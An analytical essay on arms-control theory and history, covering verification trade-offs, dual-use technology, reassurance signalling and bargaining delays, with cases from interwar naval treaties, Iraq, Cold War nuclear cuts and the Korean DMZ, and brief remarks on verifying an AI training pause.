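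The naval treaties had no inspectors and didn't need them, because shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, where spies and newspaper reporters could follow the work. The British Admiralty judged in 1932 that inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes was "clearly unnecessary", since nobody could seriously doubt the facts. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think this would matter. In the model's terms, λ was low and τ was high without B's help, so a closed deal was enough.

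Aircraft and armies were harder to watch. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice. Inspection could have helped. Under the Versailles treaty, Allied officers supervised Germany's disarmament so closely that even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted it had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement on land or air forces.

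Britain refused to have inspectors on its own soil. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote that it could accept the shortage only as long as other countries did not know about it. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

These are internal papers, so they are better evidence than speeches at a conference. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and ministers were afraid that the French would see how little the guarantee was worth. This fear differs slightly from the one in the model, because the damage would have come from a disappointed ally as well as from an enemy with better targeting information. In both cases a state has reason to hide its weakness, so the trade-off may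 be more common than the model implies.

Japan later abandoned the naval treaties. Coe and Vaynman attribute its exit to political change in Japan, so the trade-off can explain why the powers agreed to limit ships but not why the agreement ended.

### The palaces in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and sent inspectors, known as UNSCOM, to verify that it did. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end the programmes Iraq had already suspended. Both governments would have done better with a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States left it alone.

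American intelligence could not have checked such a deal on its own. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear work before 1991, and for years afterwards it hid most of its biological programme. Inspectors learned the truth only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. When American agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had concealed its programmes well in the past, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

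The inspections that could have settled the matter would have endangered Saddam's life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also ran his bodyguard, so questioning its officers about weapons would have revealed how to reach him.

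Coe and Vaynman rely here on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. On captured tapes, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's security. Almost every time Iraq blocked a visit, the site was sensitive in this way. Koblentz found much evidence against the common alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, and none for it.

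Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, the war would not have happened. The evidence for Iraq's motives is good, but this conclusion is less certain. If the US government wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, it might have invaded even a verifiably disarmed Iraq. And because Iraq meant to rearm later, a deal would have needed permanent inspections backed by a lasting threat. Coe and Vaynman point out that after the invasion American investigators established, at modest cost, that the weapons were gone. But they did so with an occupying army in the country, which no Iraqi government would have accepted as a way to prove it had disarmed.

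### Counting launchers from space

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also give away more American secrets. The agency recommended restricting inspections to protect American information, although restrictions would also help the Soviet Union hide weapons.

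In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials did not really want them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. But they also thought that without inspectors they couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union was complying, so the two sides never agreed to the freeze.

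Eight years later, the two sides signed SALT I, which had a similar purpose to the freeze but no inspectors. By then American satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited the launchers. Coe and Vaynman treat the two cases as a test of the closed-deal condition, with better satellites raising τ above the required level.

Coe and Vaynman themselves note that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. This gave it a reason to refuse even if inspections had exposed nothing, which weakens the comparison.

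*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a different account of how monitoring improved. American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet launch facilities in 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and weapons. By the early 1970s, it kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched its spacecraft on larger rockets from well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence easily told the two apart, relying on the differences between the rockets rather than on better cameras.

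In both readings, unaided monitoring became good enough, and they differ only on why. But the growth of the Soviet arsenal is a rival explanation, because it concerns whether Moscow wanted a deal at all. With only one failure and one success to compare, we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

Other Cold War episodes somewhat support the view that the concern about secrets was sincere. The Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they posed no threat to its other military capabilities, so it did not oppose inspection on principle. The United States could be just as protective of its secrets. In 1991, after Pasechnik's defection had exposed the Soviet germ-weapons programme, it opposed stronger monitoring of the Biological Weapons Convention, primarily to shield its own biological defence work.

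### When civilian and military technology look alike

Nearly every weapon technology also has civilian uses, but negotiators have had much more trouble limiting some of these technologies than others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on size and shape, how manufacturers develop the two versions, where users deploy them, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

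Poor distinguishability means that a deal needs more monitoring. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the host, because an inspector who visits one drone factory learns about many other drones, both military and commercial. Distinguishability therefore corresponds roughly to the minimum level of monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model, and integration to the maximum.

Vaynman and Volpe applied them to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed character over time, so there were 29 episodes in all.

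| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 episodes, including warships, combat aircraft and tanks. States often agreed, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections tightly. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. States sometimes agreed, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, drones and space technology after 1970. States almost never agreed. |

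Nuclear technology shows how arms control can work even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed inspectors. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so a visit to one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial know-how in nuclear energy, but they raised no wider military concerns and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

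Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of poor distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", and anti-satellite weapons are an example. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict these weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to show that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed for closer checks might create an unacceptable risk.

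Bad relations alone do not explain this, because in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making little progress, the same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles. That contrast is the best evidence that the technology itself made a difference. The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military uses of AI to fall into the dead zone. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to the verification of AI agreements. But a pause would restrict the training of models, and observing training is different from observing military uses.

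Governments can sometimes move a weapon out of the dead zone by widening the ban. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could in principle have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would then have been easy to spot, because spies would not have had to tell an army lorry from a delivery van. But the ban would have left the economy without lorries, which no government would have accepted. The model leaves out such bargains, in which states give up civilian benefits to make a military limit easier to check.

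### Inspectors who cannot help looking

The severity of the trade-off also depends on the instrument used for inspection. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, finds that new technology that improves monitoring does not always make agreement easier. A host can decide which building a human inspector enters and for how long, and can even confiscate the inspector's notes, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to restrict, because the two sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are.

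Vaynman calls this quality *demonstrable control*. The monitoring side must be able to limit what an instrument collects and prove to the host that the limit is real. Proving the limit can be harder than setting it, because showing how a sensor works may reveal the monitor's own secrets. Old, well-understood equipment therefore has an advantage over the best equipment available.

Engineers have tried to design measurements that limit what inspectors learn. An information barrier removes sensitive details before the inspector sees the result. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that two warheads are the same without revealing anything about their design. These methods make more openness acceptable because they improve detection while revealing little else. They cannot help when the fact that proves compliance is also the secret. For example, a state that reveals where its bases are so that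 others can inspect them also gives those others the locations they would need to attack.

Satellites avoid the problem because they need no permission and would take pictures with or without a treaty. They also reduce the damage that later inspections can do, since a base's location is no longer secret once anyone can buy a picture of it. Vaynman therefore expects small, cheap satellites to make agreements more likely.

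She is more pessimistic about drones flying over a host's territory by consent. A drone can easily stray from its agreed path, and proving that it hasn't might require its owner to disclose how it navigates. A host also used to know roughly which facts to hide, but when AI analyses the data, it cannot be sure what a rival might infer from many harmless ones.

Even observation flights by slow, piloted aircraft with agreed sensors have caused disputes. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. The United States left it in November 2020, after a debate in which critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure. Many experts doubted the claim, but it was still politically influential.

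### Where the theory is weaker

Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral international agency could in principle remove the trade-off by inspecting everything in B and telling A only whether B was complying. For this to work, B has to trust that A has no spies in the agency, and A has to trust the agency to report what it finds. UNSCOM did not meet the first condition in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency has done better, but the nuclear plants it inspects hold few secrets about anything else, so neutral agencies seem to work best where the trade-off is already mild.

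Coe and Vaynman's choice of cases is also open to question. They picked Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War because they differ in period, weapons and states, and they calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure reflects the size of the races but doesn't measure how often secrecy decided the outcome. For the later Cold War, they studied only two pairs of negotiations out of a much larger number.

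Vaynman and Volpe's survey of 24 technologies partly answers this objection, since it leaves less room for picking convenient examples. It is not an independent check, because Vaynman is an author of both studies. More than half of its episodes also fall into a single box of the table, so the comparison with the dead zone relies on a handful of cases. Sorting a technology also takes judgement when its features fit different boxes.

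A deeper problem is that the evidence shows what officials believed about the trade-off, and beliefs can change when the facts have not, as Soviet leaders' beliefs did before the INF Treaty of 1987. Studying beliefs is the right way to explain a decision, but it makes the theory hard to use for prediction, because a government that simply dislikes a deal can always claim that inspection would expose its secrets. Public demands for inspection are no more reliable as evidence. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own soil, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

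Private records such as the Admiralty papers and Saddam's tapes are therefore stronger evidence, but historians can usually read them only decades later. The other government has to judge a refusal when it happens, without such records. When Iraq turned inspectors away to protect Saddam's life, senior officials in Washington concluded that it was hiding weapons.

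## Third explanation: each side doubts the other's intentions

American officials read Iraq's fear of inspection as proof of guilt, and governments often make this kind of mistake. A government that knows its own motives are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it sees the rival's precautions as a sign of hostile plans. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that such misreadings, and the fear behind them, could trap two states in an arms race that neither wanted. On this view, many standoffs are assurance games, in which each side keeps racing only because it fears that the other won't stop when it does.

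### Fear that looks like aggression

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with Rousseau's story of men hunting a stag. If all of them keep to their posts, they catch it. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but will chase a rabbit if he suspects another hunter is about to. Among states, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the payoffs rank C, T, R, S from best to worst.

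States are worse off than the hunters, because much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less safe. Jervis and others call this the *security dilemma*. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

Leaders who overlook the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, whether a country that planned no attack had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson said it had none, and that any country that felt threatened should recall the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection could only be a sign that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

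Jervis found an older example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not consider a fourth case, in which neither built and both countries saved the money.

Jervis acknowledged that some rivals really are aggressive. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. That policy would have suited a Germany acting out of fear, but with Hitler in power it helped lead to a war that devastated Europe. A government therefore has to judge how likely its rival is to be merely afraid, and how sure it must be before acting on that judgement.

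### How much trust a withdrawal needs

Let *p* again be the chance that the other side will withdraw. Withdrawing is worth *p*C + (1 − *p*)S and staying is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)R. When C is larger than T, withdrawing is at least as good if

*p* ≥ (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

With the illustrative payoffs used for Siachen (C = 3, T = 2 and R = 1), the threshold is again 1/2 when S is 0 and 6/7 when S is −5. So two governments with the same beliefs about a rival can reach opposite decisions because one has more to lose. Raising C from 3 to 5 while S is 0 lowers the threshold to 1/4, so a government can also win over a doubtful rival by making the agreement worth more to the rival.

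Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited (the S payoff) drove the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait to find out. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until a Continental troublemaker's intentions were clear before responding. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it wanted to suppress revolutions in neighbouring states early.

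Doubt can also spread. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe a "Hobbesian trap" in which a small chance of meeting an aggressor leads peaceful states to attack first. The same reasoning applies to withdrawal. Suppose that one government in ten would stay in the race whatever its rival did, and that each of the other nine would leave only if it were confident enough that its rival would leave too. One needs to be 95 per cent confident, the next 85 per cent, and so on down to 15 per cent. No government knows which kind of rival it faces.

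The chance that a rival will leave is at most 90 per cent, so the government that will leave only if the chance is at least 95 per cent stays. That lowers the chance to 80 per cent, so the government that needs 85 per cent stays as well. This continues until all ten stay, although nine of them would have preferred a mutual withdrawal. The numbers are illustrative, and the process would stop earlier if the thresholds were less evenly spread. The example still shows that a standoff is weak evidence of how many aggressors there are.

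### Breaking a withdrawal into steps

Inspection can help governments in this position, because evidence that the other side is leaving raises *p*. Jervis also recommended Schelling's idea of splitting one large transaction into many small ones.

Dividing a withdrawal into equal steps leaves the threshold for each step unchanged. With ten steps, each payoff is a tenth as large, and the tenths cancel out of the formula. If S = −5, a side that considered only the first step would still need to be 6/7 sure that the other side would take it too. But it would risk losing 0.6 on that step, instead of 6 on the whole withdrawal, and afterwards it would know what the other side did.

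That knowledge is valuable. Suppose the other side will match either every step or none, and the process ends as soon as either side fails to take a step. A side that takes the first step gets 3 in total if the other side matches it. If the other side does not, it gets −0.5 for that step and 0.9 for the remaining nine tenths of the standoff, for a total of 0.4. A side that stays put gets 1.1 if the other side is willing to withdraw and 1 if it is not. Taking the first step is therefore better when *p* exceeds 0.24, far below the 6/7 needed to justify withdrawing all at once.

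In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), which he described as an arms race in reverse. One side announces a modest conciliatory act, invites the other to respond in kind, and carries out the act on schedule without waiting for an agreement. If the other side reciprocates, the next act can be bolder. The initiator keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each act was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. President Kennedy knew the book when he made an overture to Moscow in 1963.

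Osgood had tried out the idea on Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), his examples included giving up some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, so that the Soviet Union could see that no attack was coming.

Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, modelled states that repeatedly decide whether to arm without knowing each other's intentions. A peaceful state may arm for fear of falling behind, or hold back for fear of setting off a race. In this model, adding more states that will never arm makes cooperation less likely, because an aggressor has less reason to expect a response. Osgood's initiator avoids this danger as long as its rival believes that the concessions will stop unless they are reciprocated.

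### A step that an aggressor would not copy

The calculation for ten steps left out the possibility that a rival matches the first nine in order to cheat on the last. If a side gives up almost nothing by taking a step, an aggressor will take it too, so the step doesn't distinguish an aggressor from a side that wants peace. Osgood wanted steps that were safe for the side taking them, but Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance implies that a step can be too safe to reassure the other side.

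Kydd set out the theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and later extended it in a book. Each side is either peaceful or aggressive and knows only its own type. The two sides play two rounds, first a preliminary step and then the main withdrawal. The payoffs of the first step are the main payoffs multiplied by α, so a larger α means a riskier step.

For a peaceful side, let C = 3, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, as before. For an aggressive side, let T = 3 and C = 2, with R and S unchanged. Suppose each side thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other is peaceful. Without a first step, neither would risk the main withdrawal, because even a peaceful side would need that chance to be at least 1/2. Now suppose that peaceful sides take the first step, aggressive sides do not, and no side joins the main withdrawal if its rival did not take the first step.

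1. A peaceful side that takes the step can expect α from it, because it gets 3α a third of the time and nothing otherwise. In the main round it can expect 1.67.
2. If it stays put, it can expect 1.33α in the first round and 1 in the main round, when nobody will trust it. Taking the step is therefore worthwhile if α is at most 2.
3. An aggressive side that copies the step can expect 0.67α from it, and 1.67 in the main round, when it exploits a peaceful rival that has come to trust it.
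4. If it does not copy, it can expect 1.67α and then 1. Copying does not pay if α is at least 2/3.

The first step reveals who is peaceful if its stakes are between about 67 and 200 per cent of those in the main withdrawal. Aggressors would also take a smaller step, and peaceful sides wouldn't risk a larger one. Sides that trust each other less need a smaller first step. If each thinks the other has only a 1 in 10 chance of being peaceful, the stakes must be between 20 and 25 per cent of those in the main withdrawal.

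Kydd concluded in his book that peaceful states can always find a suitable signal, however mistrustful they are at the start. This depends on a condition he stated in an earlier article, that trustworthy actors must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The numbers above satisfy this condition, but others do not. If the aggressor has the payoffs from the Siachen table, where T = 10 and C = 3, and trust stays at 1 in 10, it will copy any first step smaller than about 56 per cent of the main withdrawal, because it gains so much by deceiving its rival. A peaceful side can still risk only 25 per cent, so no single first step can work as a signal.

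A step can also be too generous because it weakens the side that makes it. The model leaves this out, since its first round does not change the payoffs of the main round. If India left the Saltoro ridge to prove its good faith, even a Pakistani government that had been content with a mutual withdrawal might be tempted to seize it. The same two questions apply to an AI company that pauses training on its own: whether a company with worse intentions could accept the same losses, and whether rivals would use the pause to get ahead.

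Critics called offensive realists say that workable signals almost never exist, because a step risky enough to be convincing is too risky for a frightened state. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this claim in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired 321 people, mostly undergraduates, in repeated two-round games with payoffs in the same proportions as the 3, 2, 1 and 0 above. Players knew whether they were peaceful themselves and how likely their partner was to be peaceful, which varied from one in three to two in three. The first round's stakes ranged from one fifth of the second round's to twice as much.

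Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so a cooperative first move was better evidence of peaceful intentions when the stakes were higher. Peaceful pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes. But when players began with little trust, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at most intermediate stakes.

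Students playing for a dollar don't represent governments well, because governments have more to lose and more time to think. But the students knew the exact odds that their partner was peaceful and what each type of partner wanted. No government knows this much about a rival, so the experiment was in some ways an easy test for the theory.

### Reciprocal nuclear cuts, 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls such measures "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that the United States would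 act on its own and challenge the Soviet Union to do something comparable.

The first results came within a day. On the morning of 28 September, crews at Grand Forks in North Dakota taxied their bombers out of the alert area, according to Koch (2012), an earlier case study with the same title. By that evening no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in more than thirty years.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October. The Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, take tactical weapons off its ships and multipurpose submarines, and move warheads for anti-aircraft missiles into central storage. It too would take its bombers off alert, and it would stop nuclear tests for a year. After the Soviet Union broke up, President Yeltsin repeated the pledges for Russia on 29 January 1992. He went further on some of them, including by promising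 to destroy half of Russia's air-launched tactical weapons. Bush had announced more American cuts the day before.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest cut ever made in nuclear arsenals. According to Koch, the whole American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

The pledges were political statements without legal force, and they provided for no inspections, so neither side could check the other's warheads. This made them quick to agree, because nobody had to negotiate the access to storage sites that a treaty on warheads would have required. It also meant that nobody could settle a later dispute over whether Russia had kept its pledges. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully carried out those on weapons for its ground forces. The Russian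 foreign ministry rejected the charge and said the pledges had been gestures of goodwill that created no obligations. American officials have repeated their doubts since.

### A moratorium that one side observed

Gorbachev had tried a first step of this kind six years earlier. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. Both superpowers had observed the moratorium of 1958–61, but this time the United States kept testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and the United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

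The Reagan administration gave two kinds of reason for refusing. One was doubt, because the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests and so gave up little by pausing, and because the United States could not be certain of detecting small explosions. In Kydd's terms, an aggressor could easily have sent the same signal. The objection weakened somewhat as the halt went on, since it is harder to go without tests for a year and a half than for a few months.

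Gorbachev also tried to address doubts about detection. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. That July, American scientists set up the first instruments in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Because Moscow had long resisted foreign monitoring on its territory, allowing it so close to a secret site was better evidence of Soviet intentions than the halt itself. However, three stations run by private scientists could not verify a ban across the whole country.

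The administration also said that for as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons, the United States needed to test them to keep them reliable and to modernise them. A government that holds this view prefers to keep testing even if it is sure that its rival has stopped, so T is above C and no signal can change its choice. Many members of Congress disagreed. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained from larger ones, but it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October.

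The moratorium is therefore weak evidence that reassurance fails. It failed to persuade an administration that wanted to test anyway, but had some effect on Americans who mainly doubted Soviet good faith.

### Guard posts in Korea

The demilitarized zone between North and South Korea contained about 160 North Korean and 60 South Korean guard posts. In a military agreement of 19 September 2018, the two governments promised to remove them all, starting with eleven on each side that stood within a kilometre of each other. They removed the soldiers and weapons from these 22 posts and, by the end of November, demolished ten on each side. Each side kept one empty building for its historical value.

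On 12 December, eleven South Korean teams of seven walked across the border to inspect the northern sites, and North Korean teams inspected the southern ones the same day. Five days later, the South Korean military declared that the North's posts were no longer usable.

On paper this is close to what Osgood and Jervis recommended: both sides take a small first step, simultaneously and in equal numbers, and then look at the result. The South gave up a larger share of its posts, since eleven was about a sixth of its total and a fifteenth of the North's, but neither side's defence depended on them. Larger steps never followed, as talks on the North's nuclear weapons broke down in 2019.

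The agreement collapsed in November 2023. After North Korea launched a spy satellite, South Korea suspended the part that restricted flights near the border. North Korea then renounced the whole agreement, and within days South Korean cameras recorded North Korean soldiers rebuilding posts and bringing in heavy weapons. South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement in June 2024.

The North's quick return raised the question of what the inspectors had seen in 2018. South Korea's state audit office examined the matter and in 2025 asked prosecutors to investigate former defence officials. South Korean newspapers reported that inspectors had been unable to confirm the destruction of underground parts of the northern posts, although the military had announced complete success. The audit began under a conservative government that opposed the 2018 agreement, and the request for an investigation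 did not establish that anyone was guilty. The reported failure to confirm the destruction is still plausible, because a team on a single day's visit can see that a building is gone but not whether a bunker beneath it remains.

The episode supports the claim that small steps limit the damage if the other side reneges. South Korea lost little when the North reoccupied its sites, since it could reoccupy its own. But the step was so small that a North Korean government could have taken it whatever its intentions, so South Korea learned little from the demolition about what the North would do later. If officials in Seoul overstated what their inspectors had found, they gave the public more confidence than even that small step could justify.

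### Had the weapons lost their value?

The nuclear cuts of 1991–92 are the most successful case on this list, but if both sides had stopped wanting the weapons, they could give them up without trusting each other. By September 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Germany was united. American nuclear shells based in Germany could not have reached far beyond the territory of countries that were no longer enemies.

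Much of the evidence supports this reading. Koch notes that the only American proposals that required a Soviet response were those for talks and for the formal agreement that became the START II treaty. The United States was ready to remove its tactical weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own, which puts S above R. A side with those payoffs isn't in an assurance game, because it has no reason to fear withdrawing alone. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) adds that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Those proposals became acceptable once the military situation had changed.

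But the Soviet response mattered a great deal to Washington. A failed coup in August had shown how easily Moscow could lose control of thousands of small, scattered warheads. Sokov and Potter list this worry among Bush's motives in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. An American withdrawal could make it politically easier for Gorbachev to bring his own warheads home, even if the United States could act without his response. Reassurance may therefore explain the Soviet withdrawal better than the American one, and it may also explain why both happened so quickly.

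The two readings are also hard to separate because a weapon's value depends partly on what its owner believes about the other side. American commanders wanted nuclear artillery in Europe because they expected Soviet tanks might attack. By 1991 they no longer expected this, partly because Soviet divisions were leaving eastern Europe and partly because of what Gorbachev had said and done since 1985. In 1988 he had announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions from the region and cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. Those cuts reduced what the Soviet Union could gain by attacking, so a government that planned to attack would have lost much more by making them than one that did not. On Kydd's account they were good signals, and they helped to make the American shells useless.

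The moratorium and the guard posts do not settle the question either. The United States valued its tests and refused to stop them, while the two Koreas gave up posts they could spare. None of the three cases shows a government giving up a weapon it still badly wanted because its rival had taken a convincing first step.

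## Fourth explanation: each side still hopes to come out ahead

A government that trusts its rival and can check on it may still refuse to withdraw because it expects to win or to get better terms later. The payoff tables used so far leave out this possibility, since they allow only one way for both sides to withdraw. Real rivals must also settle who moves first, how far each will withdraw, and which weapons the deal covers. Both sides may prefer many versions of a deal to the standoff, but they will rank those versions differently.

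Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states trying to cooperate nearly always face two problems, first agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. Earlier theorists had concentrated on enforcement and concluded that rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time should find it easier to cooperate. In Fearon's model, that expectation does make enforcement easier, but it also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms.

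### Two deals and a waiting game

Suppose, for illustration, that A and B could withdraw on either of two sets of terms. One gives A 4 a year and B 2, and the other gives A 2 and B 4. If both stay in the race, each gets 1 a year. A side that cheats on a withdrawal gets 10 a year until the other finds out.

1. The rivals first ask whether each deal would last. Fearon's condition is the one already derived for hidden breaches, δⁿ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R), but C now depends on the terms. For the side with the worse terms, C is 2 and the bound is 8/9. If δ is 0.9, that side will comply only if the other can discover a breach within about a year. Equal terms of 3 each would tolerate two years.
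2. If neither deal would last, the two sides have no reason to bargain seriously. If only one would last, they have nothing to bargain over. If both would last, each side waits for the other to give in.
3. The side that outlasts its rival gains an extra 2 a year. If it discounts the future by a tenth each year, this prize is worth 20. Waiting costs it 1 a year, the difference between the worse terms and the standoff.
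4. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival gives in that year, multiplied by 20, covers the cost of 1. The chance must therefore be 5 per cent. The same holds for the rival, so a deal has about a 10 per cent chance each year and takes ten years on average.

If *D* is the yearly difference between the better and worse terms, *H* the yearly cost of holding out and *r* the discount rate, the average wait is *D*/(2*rH*). When *r* is 0.1, the wait averages ten years, and the losses from waiting leave each side with an expected total of only 20, no more than if it had accepted the worse terms on the first day. An immediate deal giving each side 3 a year would have been worth 30 to each. Halving *r* to 0.05 doubles the average wait to twenty years, although it also makes either deal easier to enforce.

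This is the slowest outcome possible in the model, and the two sides agree sooner when holding out does them more harm. In Fearon's own example, the worse deal improves on the standoff by 5 a year and the better one by 6. With the same discount rate, they agree within a year 63 per cent of the time.

Rival governments may fail to split the difference because neither knows how much the other loses by holding out. In models where both sides know this and can propose any split, they usually agree on one at once. In a second version of the model, the better terms are worth 1 a year more than the worse ones, and each side knows only that the other loses between 1 and 2 a year by holding out. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a side that loses 1.5 a year holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 for about seventeen. Waiting is better evidence of strength than a claim is, because a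 weak side could make the same claim but could not bear the same delay. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory doesn't settle how often such delays occur when many compromises are possible.

The model is also a reason for caution about the historical record. Governments bargain seriously only when they expect an agreement to last, so studies of negotiations will find officials arguing more about terms than about cheating. Such studies will miss the cases in which fear of cheating prevented serious talks.

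### Who would be exposed first

On 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The terms in dispute included the order in which each side would give something up. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, traces the plan to a report released that March by two groups under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The report proposed international ownership of dangerous atomic activities.

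Baruch added penalties for violations. He also insisted that no state could use its United Nations veto to escape them, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its own bombs only after an international authority could ensure that nobody else could build one.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days later. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and would not give up its veto. In October its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

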